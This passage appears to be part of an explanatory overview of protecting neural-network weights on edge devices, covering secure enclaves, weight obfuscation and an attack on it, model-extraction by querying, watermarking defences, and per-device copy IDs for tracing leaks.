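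Several systems keep only part of the network inside the device's secure enclave. NNSplitter protects 0.002% of the weights, and without them the network's accuracy drops to 10%. Other systems pass disguised weights to faster chips outside the enclave and correct the results inside it. An attack called ArrowMatch broke some light disguises by comparing the weights with those of the public model the developer started from. A stronger disguise, proposed in the same paper as the attack, adds 46% to the running time.

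Even a perfect enclave protects only the weights. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* distinguishes three attackers: one who recovers usable weights, one who copies a locked network, and one who just keeps querying the device. The third can still train an imitation on the device's answers. *T2S* (2026) addresses this threat by simulating a theft during marking and adjusting the network until the imitation also learns the planted answers. The owner needs more graphics memory to do this, and the paper recommends the method for device networks of moderate size.

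Enclaves and copy IDs also affect how the owner maintains the devices. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* recommends keeping an approved description of the network and software on every device. If all copies are identical, the owner can check them for tampering with one checksum. Giving each copy its own ID means the owner needs a separate checksum for every device and a separately marked file for each device at every update. After tracing a leak, the owner can cut the device off from future updates and keys but cannot recall weights that somebody has already extracted.
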